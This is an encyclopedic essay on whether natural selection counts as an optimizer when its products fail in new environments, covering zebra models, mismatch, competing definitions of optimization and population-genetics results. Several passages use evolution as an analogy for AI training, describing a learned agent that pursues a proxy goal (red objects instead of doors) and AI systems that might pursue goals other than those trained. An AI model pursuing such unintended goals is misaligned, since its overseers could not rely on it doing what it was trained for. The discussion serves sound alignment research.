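# Evolution as optimization when its products fail in a changed environment

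## What is in dispute when evolution is called an optimizer?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable types leave more offspring than others. Many biologists, philosophers and computer scientists call it an optimization process, which is roughly a process that tends to find or produce things that score high on some criterion, in this case reproductive success. But organisms with a long history of selection behind them often do badly when their surroundings change. *Evolution*, an encyclopedia page on the forum LessWrong, summarizes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI) whose essays the forum hosts. The human taste for sugar and fat helped people when calories were scarce, but it harms them now that candy bars are cheap. The dispute is over whether such failures count against calling evolution an optimizer, and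 the people who disagree often have different things in mind.

### Selection, fitness and environment

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, explains selection with a herd of zebras. All of them run slowly until one fast zebra appears through mutation or migration. Fast zebras escape predators more often than slow ones and so leave more offspring. For simplicity, Sober assumes that each foal has one parent and runs as fast as that parent did, so the share of fast zebras grows each generation until no slow ones remain. If every zebra ran at the same speed, or if speed did not affect how many foals a zebra left, there would be no selection on speed.

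Fitness is the expected number of offspring of a type in a stated environment. It is an expected number because the fitter type can still lose by bad luck. Sober compares two biased coins, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and the other with 0.7. In ten tosses each, the 0.7 coin may still come out ahead, but in a thousand it almost certainly will not. Likewise, a fitter type can die out in a small herd, where chance has a larger effect. The environment matters even more here, because a thick coat has one fitness in the Arctic and another in the Sahara.

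Mean fitness is the average fitness of all members of a population. If a share p of the herd is fast, and fast and slow zebras have fitnesses w_F and w_S, then mean fitness is

w̄ = p·w_F + (1 − p)·w_S

and the share of fast zebras in the next generation is p·w_F / w̄. Fast zebras therefore gain ground whenever w_F is larger than w_S. Take 1.1 and 1.0 as made-up values. Fast zebras then go from 1% of the herd to 99% in about 97 generations, and mean fitness climbs from 1.001 to 1.099.

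Selection can lower mean fitness, as it does in another version of Sober's story. Fast zebras kick up more dust, and lions find herds by looking for dust on the horizon. The lions then chase the slow zebras in the herd. A fast zebra still does better than a slow one in the same herd, but every zebra does worse as fast ones become common. Suppose the fitness of each type drops by 0.3 as the herd goes from all slow to all fast. Fast zebras keep their lead of 0.1, so they take over just as before, while mean fitness falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

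Whether selection made the herd worse depends on what counts as the environment, which generally means everything that determines how well a type reproduces. If the environment includes the other zebras and their dust, one can equally say that selection kept favouring the better type while the environment deteriorated.

Selection also works within constraints, which limit the variants available and the conditions they face. Sober borrows an example from the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which longer leg bones make an animal faster but also break more easily. Legs both long and strong would be best, but if no zebra can have them, the only options are long, weak legs and short, strong ones, and the better trade-off spreads. According to Sober, modellers claim only that the fittest of the available types evolves. He adds that even this can fail because of chance, the way genes pass traits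 on, or lack of time.

### The process and its products

In the zebra story, the make-up of the herd changes while each zebra's speed stays the same, and "selection" is the name for that process. Its products are organisms and their traits, such as fast zebras, long legs and a liking for sugar. Sober distinguishes the process from its products. For him, the laws of selection hold whether they help or harm anyone, much as light passing from air into water takes the quickest path without any benefit to the light. But traits evolve because they are good for the individuals that have them.

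Knowing whether a population moved toward fitter types may not settle whether a particular organism is doing well, or vice versa. Selection for fitness can produce an organism that has no internal drive toward fitness. Yudkowsky calls organisms "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", where an adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it in the past. Taste buds, for example, still respond to sugar regardless of how it now affects the person eating it.

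In the online essay *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Stephen Fowler gives a reason to doubt that evolution is an optimizer. When a person designs a bottle cap, the system that optimizes is separate from the thing it optimizes, but evolution has no such separate system. One reader replied that some optimization processes have a system running them and some do not, and that none of the usual arguments depend on this difference. The reader seems right, at least for failed products. Evolution lacks a designer whether its products succeed or fail, so the lack of one cannot be why a change of environment should affect whether evolution counts as an optimizer.

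### The objection and the reply

Set out in steps, the objection from failure is this:

1. An optimization process yields things that score high on its criterion.
2. If natural selection has a criterion, it is fitness.
3. Organisms that natural selection has shaped often score low on fitness once conditions change.
4. So natural selection is not an optimization process.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. Biologists speak of mismatch when a trait that selection favoured in a past environment does worse in the present one, and a Prosocial World (2024) article calls mismatch very common, because genetic change takes time to catch up. The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, went further. Within a few thousand years, too short a time for large genetic changes, every living species has met drastic changes in climate, predators, food and shelter, and Skinner concluded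 that no land mammal now lives in the environment that selected its main genetic features. The objection would then reach far beyond the sweet tooth. (Living in a changed environment is not the same as failing in it, though. Plenty of land mammals are doing fine.)

The trouble is in premise 1, which leaves out the conditions under which the things have to score high. A defender of evolution as an optimizer can fill the gap:

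1. A type has a fitness only in a stated environment.
2. Whether a process optimizes depends on how it ranked its candidates, by its own criterion and in the conditions under which it ran.
3. When an organism does badly in new conditions, those conditions played no part in the ranking that produced it.
4. So its failure there does not show that the process failed to optimize.

People apply this standard elsewhere with little objection. An engineer who finds the lightest bridge that will carry horse carts has solved an optimization problem, even if the bridge later proves too weak for lorries.

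This defence rebuts one kind of evidence against calling evolution an optimizer, but someone still has to show that selection raised fitness in the old conditions. The defence is also too easy to make if its defenders can choose those conditions afterwards, since one can imagine a past in which almost any trait would have been useful. They therefore need independent evidence of what the earlier environment was like.

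Unlike an engineer, selection never produces a finished design, because selection under new conditions begins as soon as a generation meets them. Skinner gives the example of a dog turning around before it lies down, which may once have made a bed in grass or brush but does nothing on a smooth floor. He supposed that if dogs now do this less often, it is because selection no longer maintains the habit. Someone therefore has to decide what period "the conditions under which it ran" covers, and for a lineage that is still reproducing, that period has no natural end.

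### Three questions in one

Much of the argument goes astray because "does evolution optimize?" can mean at least three things.

The dispute can be about whether selection raises fitness at all. That question concerns how selection works while outside conditions stay the same, so candy bars have no bearing on it. The dusty zebras do, because their mean fitness falls even though their climate, lions and grass don't change. The zebras are a problem for anyone who thinks an optimizer must raise mean fitness, but someone who requires only that the fitter type spread can accept both of Sober's stories.

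The dispute can also be about whether selection has a single objective that stays the same when conditions change. An objective is the criterion by which an optimization process ranks its candidates. Suppose a cold climate turns warm and thin coats replace thick ones. One description is that the criterion was always reproduction, and only the coat that best met it changed. Another is that selection was for thick coats and is now for thin ones. Kaj Sotala leans toward the second description in the discussion under his essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*. He points to bacteria in which selection sometimes favors making a toxin and its antidote and sometimes favors making neither, and compares this to training a Go-playing program first to win and then to lose. His opponent in the exchange holds that the program is rewarded for winning throughout and only needs different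 tactics against different rivals.

A reader of Fowler's essay argues similarly that reproductive success is the fixed measure and that a new environment is like a new set of training data. On that view, the sweet tooth is an example of what machine-learning researchers call dataset shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. The two sides agree on the facts about coats and bacteria but disagree about which part of those facts to call the objective.

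The dispute can also be about whether the results of selection should carry over to new conditions. Someone can believe that selection raised fitness for a hundred thousand years, with reproduction as its criterion throughout, and still expect its products to fail in a new environment, because high fitness in one environment does not entail high fitness in another. The sweet tooth is good evidence on this question but very little evidence on any other. The objection from failure depends on treating a fair answer to this question ("often not") as an answer to whether selection raises fitness at all.

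### Learning as a comparison

Phylogenetic adaptation occurs in a lineage across generations, by natural selection, while ontogenetic adaptation occurs in one organism during its life, by learning or other adjustment. Skinner, who wrote "phylogenic" and "ontogenic", compared the two using spiders and fishermen. Spiders that built effective webs were more likely to leave offspring, and people who set a net in a way that caught fish were more likely to set it that way again. Only past results can have influenced how the web is built and the net is set, though both seem directed at a future catch.

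Learned behaviour also fails in changed conditions. As part of a scheme for guiding missiles, Skinner trained a hungry pigeon to peck at a target on a plastic disk, rewarding it with food on a schedule that produced very fast pecking. The pigeon began to peck at its food so fast that it could not take the grain into its mouth, and it began to starve. What it had learned was disrupting its inherited way of feeding. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals to perform, met what may be the reverse problem. A pig that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food began to drop them and root at them along the way, and it became slower and slower over some weeks. Skinner thought it plausible, though not certain, that the rooting was inherited food-getting behaviour that interfered with the pig's training.

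The comparison with learning tests the objection on a case where intuitions differ. Few people would deny that training adapted the pigeon's pecking to the disk merely because the same pecking was useless at the food tray. If failure outside the original conditions does not disqualify learning, it does not disqualify evolution either, unless the two differ in some other way. As quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues* page, Skinner wrote that natural selection "prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the selecting past", and he wrote the same of learning by reinforcement. But failing in the same way is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. Skinner also held that the two processes of selection are "very different", and he warned against describing their products with a single set of terms.

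### Where the dispute is conducted

The argument began in population genetics, the mathematical study of how types change in frequency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the central idea of Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) is that selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve. The book also introduced a theorem about selection and fitness that biologists still interpret differently. In 1931, Sewall Wright gave other causes a larger role, and in 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as the best solution to some problem.

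Philosophers of biology have since tried to separate the claims in that quarrel, distinguishing the view that selection produces the best available traits from the view that looking for good design is a useful way to do research. *Optimization in Evolutionary Ecology* adds that a model that treats selection as maximizing something may describe the outcome correctly but misdescribe the process that produced it. Psychologists of learning, especially Skinner, started from learning instead and asked whether reinforcement works on behaviour as selection works on lineages.

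The dispute has most recently arisen in online debate about AI, where some writers use evolution as a model for training. They argue that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (a measure of reproductive success that also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives), but humans ended up pursuing many other things, so an AI trained for one goal may also end up pursuing others. Sotala doubts that evolution had a single objective for humans to depart from. Jacob Cannell, in the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, accepts that evolution had this objective but denies that humans have failed at it, since the species has been enormously successful by that measure. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that the sudden growth of human abilities had causes specific to evolution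 and so gives no general reason to expect the same from AI training.

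## Which definitions of optimization does natural selection meet?

Nearly every process meets the rough definition of an optimization process as one that produces things that score high on some criterion. Any object, even a rock, gets a perfect score on the criterion "being exactly this object", so whatever made it counts as an optimizer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described the problem using a trained model M, which is the best possible answer to a function that gives 1 to M and 0 to everything else.

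If people may pick the criterion afterwards to fit the result, failure becomes impossible. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that one can credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it meets in any situation. By this standard, a person who eats too many candy bars also succeeds completely at behaving like that person. No change of environment can then count against evolution, but calling evolution an optimizer also says nothing about it.

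The web page *Defining optimization* lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases for a formal definition, and describes finding such a definition as an open research problem. Current definitions each have a clause that excludes rocks and bottle caps. Natural selection satisfies some of these clauses more easily than others, and only a few of them depend on whether its products later fail.

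### Benefit as the reason a trait spreads

Light's quickest path minimizes the travel time t and therefore maximizes 1/t, so the mathematics alone does not distinguish it from optimization. Sober calls reasoning about such minima and maxima "extremal thinking". It is about optimization only if the description includes a notion of better and worse and the outcome comes about because it is better. Light's path meets neither condition, while fast running in zebras meets both, because it is a better trait for a zebra to have and spreads for that reason.

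Natural selection meets this test through the traits it produces, and the test depends on why a trait spread in the past. Sober warns against confusing that reason with what the trait is good for now. Sea turtles dig nests with their forelimbs, but they had forelimbs long before they came out of the sea to nest. Insect wings apparently began to evolve because they helped regulate temperature, and only later helped insects fly. So a trait's present success doesn't prove that selection first favoured it for its present use, and present failure, as with the sweet tooth, is equally poor evidence that selection never favoured it.

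The test leaves open how good the result was at the time. Sober grants that selection is part of any plausible explanation of the vertebrate eye, but adds that some features of the eye may be the best available while others are not. He compares evolving traits to falling objects. Gravity pulls on both a feather and a bowling ball, but air resistance affects the feather far more. Likewise, selection may be almost the only influence on one trait and one of several on another. If biologists found that a trait was worse than some available alternative even in the old environment, after selection had had plenty of time to work, that would count against selection as an optimizer of that trait, but candy bars don't provide evidence of this kind.

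### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when a trained AI model is itself an optimizer, so they based their definition on a system's internal workings rather than its behaviour alone. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

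They then use the example of evolution, which they say selects organisms, to a first approximation, by their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out rules of thumb that selection favoured. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and those goals differ from inclusive genetic fitness. For example, a decision not to have children may serve a person's goals very well but result in low fitness.

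Such failures do not disqualify evolution on this view, because whether a process is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues set out to explain failures of this kind. They imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors, the agent may head for red objects that are not doors. It has then failed at finding doors, but the training algorithm still searched according to the objective its programmers gave it.

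It is less clear whether natural selection has the required structure. Fowler thinks it does not, and gives two reasons that bear on this definition. The first, which Fowler calls weak, is that evolution is not a separate system. Anyone who replies that the system optimizes itself has to say which system that is. Fowler's candidates are the environment, all carbon-based structures on Earth, or all matter on the planet's surface, none of which is what people normally mean by "evolution".

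The stronger reason is that nature contains no single explicit representation of fitness, whereas someone who trains a model can write down the objective function that scores it. Lions catch slow zebras, for example, without anyone calculating the zebras' expected number of offspring.

Byrnes replied that an explicit objective makes no difference to what a process does. Imagine two ways of training the same language model. One program calculates the objective, while the other runs on clever hardware that makes exactly the same changes to the model and never calculates it. Both produce the same model for the same reason, so it would be odd to call only one of them an optimizer. Fowler guessed that the second kind would be wildly inefficient. Byrnes then gave an example that fits in one line of code, a step of Newton's method for finding 1/√x:

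new y = y · (1.5 − x·y²/2)

Repeating this step brings y closer to 1/√x, the value at which |x − 1/y²| is smallest. With x = 4, the right answer is 0.5, and a first guess of 0.3 becomes 0.396, then 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998. The computer never calculates |x − 1/y²|. Similarly, in natural selection, births and deaths change the make-up of a herd directly, and the fitnesses appear only in the biologist's equation.

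The example seems decisive against requiring an explicit objective. But without that requirement, the definition may again count the formation of a rock as optimization, and Byrnes guessed that the requirement was meant to prevent this. He proposed a looser rule, under which someone must be able to deduce the objective fairly easily by inspecting how the process works, without running the whole process. This rule would still exclude rocks, because nobody could deduce the objective "become exactly this rock" from the workings of geology. Natural selection plausibly meets the rule. If types differ in how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents, the types that leave more offspring tend to spread, and one can know this before knowing which types they are.

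Fowler came away "fairly confident" that this part of the definition needed changing, but still saw one difference between evolution and a program that learns chess. Someone can find the program's stored conditions for checkmate and edit them, while the nearest equivalent for evolution is to change the environment. Fowler also explained that the argument was aimed at the definition, which seems the right target, and was no reason to doubt every conclusion that people draw from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect their comparison with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and present it mainly as an "evocative analogy".

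### Recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) requires neither a separate system nor an explicit objective. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, even when disturbed along the way. One example is a program that approaches the square root of two by many small corrections. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it still reaches the right answer. Similarly, builders who find a wall missing in the morning rebuild it.

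Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one while they are bouncing changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there. The bottle cap fails because the target is no smaller than the basin. Water inside the bottle stays there, but a water molecule outside has no tendency to go back in.

Fowler's question about which system does the optimizing does not apply here. Flint points out that a tree can grow back after someone cuts it at the trunk, yet it does not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Asking for the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint adds that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth. The tree is therefore an example of a product of selection, and selection itself has to be tested against the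 definition separately.

The zebras provide one. The configuration is the share of fast zebras in the herd, the target is any share of at least 90%, and fast and slow zebras have fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, as before. If a disease reduces the fast ones to 5% of the herd, selection brings them back to 90% in about 54 generations. Apart from the effects of chance, selection brings the herd to the target from any starting share above zero, so the basin is wide. But once the last fast zebra dies, selection cannot restore the type until mutation or migration supplies another.

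Flint's definition, unlike those of Sober and of Hubinger and colleagues, includes recovery from disturbances, so failure in a changed environment can count against classing something as an optimizing system. Flint treats the surroundings as part of the system, which makes a change of climate a disturbance. If a slight warming stops a population from moving towards its target, the population is at best a fragile optimizing system.

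But every basin has an edge, and Flint says that a system "dies" beyond it. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system even if it doesn't return after being thrown over the ridge. Byrnes's line of code also leaves its basin if x = 4 and the first guess is 2 instead of 0.3, when the next two values are −13 and 4,374.5. A failure in new conditions therefore shows where the basin ends. It refutes the claim of optimization only if those conditions were said to be inside the basin. One reviewer of the essay called the phrase about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still in its basin must, by definition, keep heading for the target.

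The result of Flint's test also depends on whether it is applied to an animal or to a population. An animal with a thick coat may overheat and die when the climate warms. A population that includes some thin-coated animals can shift towards thin coats over many generations, partly because thick-coated animals die. One animal's death is therefore evidence of how well its body copes with heat, not evidence against selection. The test of selection is whether types that suit the new conditions become common before the population dies out.

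Even a population meets Flint's definition only for some targets. If the target is "mostly thick coats", the population leaves it when the climate warms and does not return. If the target is instead any situation in which the most common coat is the one whose bearers reproduce best in the current climate, whether thick in the cold or thin in the warmth, the population does return. Flint requires the target to be the same before and after the disturbance, but both targets meet that requirement, so the definition does not determine which one to use.

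An online commenter passed on a colleague's much wider proposal. The system is all the matter on a planet, and the target is any arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. If a predator eats all its prey and then dies out, the remaining animals settle into a new balance, and the system has reached its target despite losing two species. Life on Earth may well behave like this, but we would learn little from that about whether selection favours the fitter type.

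A similar definition is much older than Flint's essay. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Ernest Nagel's 1977 argument that goal-directed systems can reach their goal from many starting points and by different routes, and keep to it despite disturbances, as the human body does when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. Nagel added a further requirement to exclude a marble that rolls down the side of a bowl and stops at the bottom, because simple physical law explains its motion. Flint accepts a ball in a valley as a weak case of optimization. Sober would presumably exclude the marble, as Nagel does, because it doesn't benefit from reaching the bottom. Flint's test is therefore easier for natural selection to pass than Sober's.

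### Improbability measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target a process has hit. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome without optimization. One then adds up the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and calls the total q. The optimization power is

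bits = log₂(1/q)

An outcome in the best half scores one bit, and every further halving of the target adds another.

A stretch of DNA ten letters long has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, since each letter can be any of four. The simplest baseline makes them all equally likely. Suppose selection in one environment has made one sequence common, and 1,024 sequences, including that one, would give at least as many expected offspring there. Then q is 1/1,024 and the result scores 10 bits. If the environment changes so that 524,288 sequences would do at least as well as the common one, q under the new ranking is 1/2 and the result scores 1 bit.

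The 10 bits measure what selection achieved under the ranking that applied at the time, and the 1 bit measures how good the same sequence is under a different ranking, so the difference does not mean that selection lost nine bits of past work. Because the measure requires a ranking, anyone who wants to count a later failure has to state that they are using the new one.

The score also depends on the baseline. A ten-letter sequence has 30 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. If the common sequence arose by one mutation, and only 3 of its ancestor's 30 neighbours do at least as well as it does, it scores just 3.3 bits against a baseline of single random mutations. Using the larger figure means crediting selection with everything that makes the sequence better than random letters, while the smaller one covers only the latest step.

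Yudkowsky guards against rankings invented after the fact by requiring that viewing something as an optimizer should shorten the description of what happens. Some mind might have wanted exactly the sequence produced by thirty random-looking coin tosses, but saying so doesn't shorten the description, because one still has to list the tosses. Saying that a coin wants to land heads doesn't help either if it always does, because "it always lands heads" is already short. The idea of optimization is useful when people can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Selection often looks like this. Someone who knows that fast zebras escape more often can predict a herd of fast zebras without knowing which foals lions will catch.

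Readers of the essay raised two objections that matter for evolution. The first is that the measure ignores the number of trials. Selection takes enormous numbers of births and deaths to reach its score, but it would get the same score if it had found the same sequence in a dozen tries. The second is that an improbable result need not be evidence of optimization. If any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was present, even though chance produces a result at least that good only once in 1,024 times. Biologists therefore need other evidence that selection acted before they can attribute the result to it.

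### One final output or a continuing course

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that "optimization" covers two kinds of process that people should distinguish. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and finds better ones over many rounds. Earlier trials do not affect the quality of later candidates, and only the final output matters. A control process has only one course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly a thousand paths and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects where it can go next.

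Demski calls evolution "obviously a selection process", but it fits the description awkwardly. A programmer can run a search for a million rounds and ignore the bad candidates along the way, whereas a lineage has to survive every generation. What spreads now can also change what does well later, as when fast zebras filled the air with dust. Demski admits that evolution seems much more like an online algorithm, whose results matter as they arrive, than an offline one, where only the end result matters.

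The distinction between selection and control affects whether later failure is relevant. If natural selection compares types under the conditions of the time, the winner may do badly under other conditions without any fault in the comparison. Control is different because a controller has to deal with changing conditions, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. By that standard, a lineage that dies out when the climate shifts has failed, however well its members had done under selection beforehand. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing one process, in which case both judgements can be correct.

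Individual organisms can be controllers too. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats and notes that search processes, including natural selection, often produce effective controllers. A plant that flowers during a warm spell in January and loses its blossom to frost has failed as a controller, but this does not imply that natural selection failed to compare plants in past winters.

The online essay *Optimisation* instead distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by selection. A hacker predicts how to get into a secure system, while bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without predicting anything. According to the essay, selection creates things that generalize "pretty poorly" to new conditions. If that is right, we would expect selection to produce traits such as a sweet tooth that now does harm. The essay supports the claim with examples, such as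 contraceptives and ice cream, but does not test it. Things that people design by prediction also fail in new conditions, as a bridge built for horse carts might under a lorry, so failure alone cannot show whether something came from prediction or selection.

### Okasha and the word "algorithm"

In one online exchange, a commenter wrote that evolution is not an optimization algorithm, and that Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) discusses the common misconception that it is. Another replied that the book never uses the word "algorithm" and repeatedly acknowledges that selection is an optimizing process, quoting the line "selection is obviously [to some degree] an optimizing process". A third commenter saw little difference between a process and an algorithm and was happy to use either word.

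Robert A. Wilson's review helps explain how the book could support both sides. According to Wilson, Okasha defends treating organisms as agents that pursue goals, provided that an organism's traits serve a single overall goal, but thinks that treating natural selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. Okasha also concludes that theory does not justify a general claim that selection maximizes fitness. In a sentence that Wilson quotes, Okasha writes that adaptationism "must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

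In his later paper, Okasha says that nobody who accepts Darwin's theory can regard evolution as "in any sense goal-directed", although its products are. He is referring to the old belief that evolution follows a plan. Selection can make the fitter type common without a plan, so his statement is compatible with calling selection an optimizing process in Sober's sense. It is harder to reconcile with Nagel's account of goals or Flint's account of optimization, because a herd that returns to 90% fast zebras from almost any starting share seems to have the properties that Nagel required.

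The first commenter is therefore right about Okasha if an "optimization algorithm" must guarantee that fitness rises, but wrong if it only has to tend to favour fitter types. The doubts that Wilson reports come from the mathematical models in which selection maximizes fitness. All of these models rely on assumptions that sometimes fail even in an unchanged environment, so the doubts also have little to do with candy bars.

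## Does natural selection maximize fitness in a constant environment?

If climate, food, predators and diseases stay the same for thousands of generations and fitness still falls, or stops short of the best available, a change in outside conditions cannot be the cause. Ecologists often assume that selection instead maximizes fitness within whatever constraints apply, but most population geneticists doubt that this assumption can be justified.

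### Four claims under one name

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch attributes part of the disagreement to the word "maximize", which covers four claims. They differ in whose fitness they concern and in whether they describe equilibria or the direction of evolutionary change. An equilibrium is a state in which gene frequencies no longer change, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

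| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | **MAX-A:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | **MAX-B:** away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards higher mean fitness. |
| Fitness of each individual | **MAX-C:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the trait that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible options. | **MAX-D:** away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards the state in which every organism has that trait. |

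MAX-A and MAX-B come from Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of a population climbing a landscape whose height is mean fitness. The two claims are independent. A population could climb at every step and still stop partway up a slope, or it could stay on any peak it occupied without ever moving towards one. MAX-C and MAX-D are closer to economics, because they treat an organism as if it were choosing the best option open to it. This is only an analogy, so it can apply to plants as well as people.

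### When mean fitness does rise

An animal usually carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The variants of a gene are its alleles, and the pair an animal carries is its genotype. Birch notes that selection on a single gene reliably increases mean fitness, and that the stable equilibria are the maxima of mean fitness, under three conditions: the population mates at random, the genotypes differ only in their chance of surviving to breed, and that chance does not depend on how common each genotype is. MAX-A and MAX-B therefore both hold in this case.

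If q is the share of one of two alleles and w̄ is mean fitness, the change in q over one generation is

Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2w̄] · (dw̄/dq)

The part in square brackets is positive whenever both alleles are present, so an allele spreads exactly when increasing its frequency would raise mean fitness, and it stops spreading where the slope dw̄/dq is zero. In lecture notes on population genetics, Barton (2016) describes the change in allele frequency as proportional to the gradient of log mean fitness. The population may still reach a peak that is lower than another one nearby.

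Sickle-cell anaemia is the usual example. One copy of the allele S protects people against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. Let A be the ordinary allele, and take AA, AS and SS to have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2 where malaria is common. (The numbers are illustrative.) An A allele meets another A with probability 1 − q and an S with probability q, so its average fitness is 0.9(1 − q) + q. For an S allele the average is (1 − q) + 0.2q. The two are equal when

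q = 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11

and selection moves the population to this value from either side. Mean fitness is 0.9 + 0.2q − 0.9q², which is highest at the same q, where it comes to about 0.91. Without S it would be 0.90.

At this equilibrium 79% of people are AA, 20% are AS and about 1% are SS. MAX-A is true of this population because mean fitness is as high as it can be under random mating, but MAX-C is false because four people in five lack the best genotype, AS. Selection cannot make everyone AS, because on average a quarter of the children of two AS parents are AA and a quarter are SS. If everyone were AS, mean fitness would be 1, but it would drop to 0.775 among their children. Sober makes the same point with a zebra herd that never becomes entirely fast because its fastest runners carry two different alleles.

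If malaria is then removed, the fitness of AA rises to 1. Mean fitness jumps from 0.91 to 0.99, although nobody's genes have changed. The average fitness of an S allele is still 0.91, but that of an A allele has risen to 1, so selection now opposes S. The share of S halves in about 12 generations and takes about 23 more to halve again. The decline slows because when S is rare, nearly all its copies are in AS people, who now have the same fitness as AA people.

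The S allele is now a clear case of mismatch, but some children were also born with sickle-cell anaemia in the old environment, while selection was keeping mean fitness at its maximum. We therefore cannot tell from the disease alone whether the environment has changed.

### Two genes and Moran's result

The rule for a single gene breaks down once fitness depends on how two genes combine. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed this in 1964, and Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three negative results from that work:

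1. The frequencies of the alleles do not by themselves determine mean fitness.
2. The states in which a population comes to rest do not, in general, correspond to stationary values of mean fitness, such as a peak.
3. Mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. One gene has alleles A and a, and another gene on a different chromosome has alleles B and b. An animal that carries all four alleles has a fitness of 1, and every other animal has a fitness of 0.9. At the start, half of all eggs and sperm carry A with B, and the other half carry a with b. Random mating then gives half the animals all four alleles, so mean fitness is 0.95.

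When those animals breed, recombination mixes the alleles they received from their two parents, so some of their eggs and sperm carry A with b or a with B. Mean fitness falls from 0.950 to 0.931, then to 0.926, and settles at 0.925. By then the four combinations are equally common, and only a quarter of the animals have the best genotype. This equilibrium is stable even though mean fitness is not at a maximum. The decline does not show up in the allele frequencies, which stay at exactly one half for all four alleles.

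Birch argues that selection can fail to maximize fitness because of how alleles are inherited. An allele spreads if its present carriers are fitter on average than other animals, but their offspring inherit it in new combinations with other alleles, where it may do harm.

A defender of MAX-B could fairly blame recombination. In the made-up case, selection favours the two good combinations in every generation, and recombination breaks them up faster. But in a sexual species, selection affects later generations only through eggs and sperm, so a claim about what selection would do without recombination describes a process that no such species undergoes. Moran's result also doesn't depend on mutation, migration or luck, the usual explanations when a population fails to improve.

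How much damage this does depends on epistasis, in which one gene's effect on fitness depends on another gene. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) reports that in the standard model of two genes without epistasis, mean fitness always rises until the population reaches equilibrium. Barton similarly extends the rule of rising mean fitness to many genes, provided that fitnesses are constant and the alleles of different genes occur together no more often than expected by chance. With epistasis, mathematicians have found models in which gene frequencies cycle stably forever, even though the fitness of every genotype is fixed. This happens when selection and recombination are of similar strength.

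These proofs show that a population can lose fitness in this way, but not how often wild populations do. In the hypothetical example, the loss was less than 3%.

### When success depends on rivals

Frequency dependence can do far more harm, and it needs neither sex nor recombination. Imagine animals that feed on a shared resource, some with restraint and others by grabbing whatever they can. Let x be the share of grabbers, and let each type produce offspring of its own kind, in these numbers:

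- restrained animals: 10 − 6x
- grabbers: 12 − 6x

A grabber leaves two more offspring than a restrained animal, however common grabbers are, so grabbers take over. If x is the fraction of grabbers, mean fitness is (1 − x)(10 − 6x) + x(12 − 6x), which simplifies to 10 − 4x. Mean fitness falls in every generation, from 10 when no animals grab to 6 when all do.

The same happened to the dusty zebras. Both cases refute MAX-A and MAX-B, although the fittest available type evolves in each.

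The grabbers could even destroy the population. If an animal has to produce eight offspring on average to replace itself, numbers grow while grabbers are rare and begin to shrink once more than half the animals grab. (A smaller population might then compete less, which the formulas ignore.)

Experiments with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* have produced real collapses. When these bacteria starve, they gather into fruiting bodies and some turn into spores. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* describes defectors, mutants that make less of a signal molecule needed for normal development. Some of these defectors are cheats, meaning they do better than their cooperative parent strain when the two are mixed.

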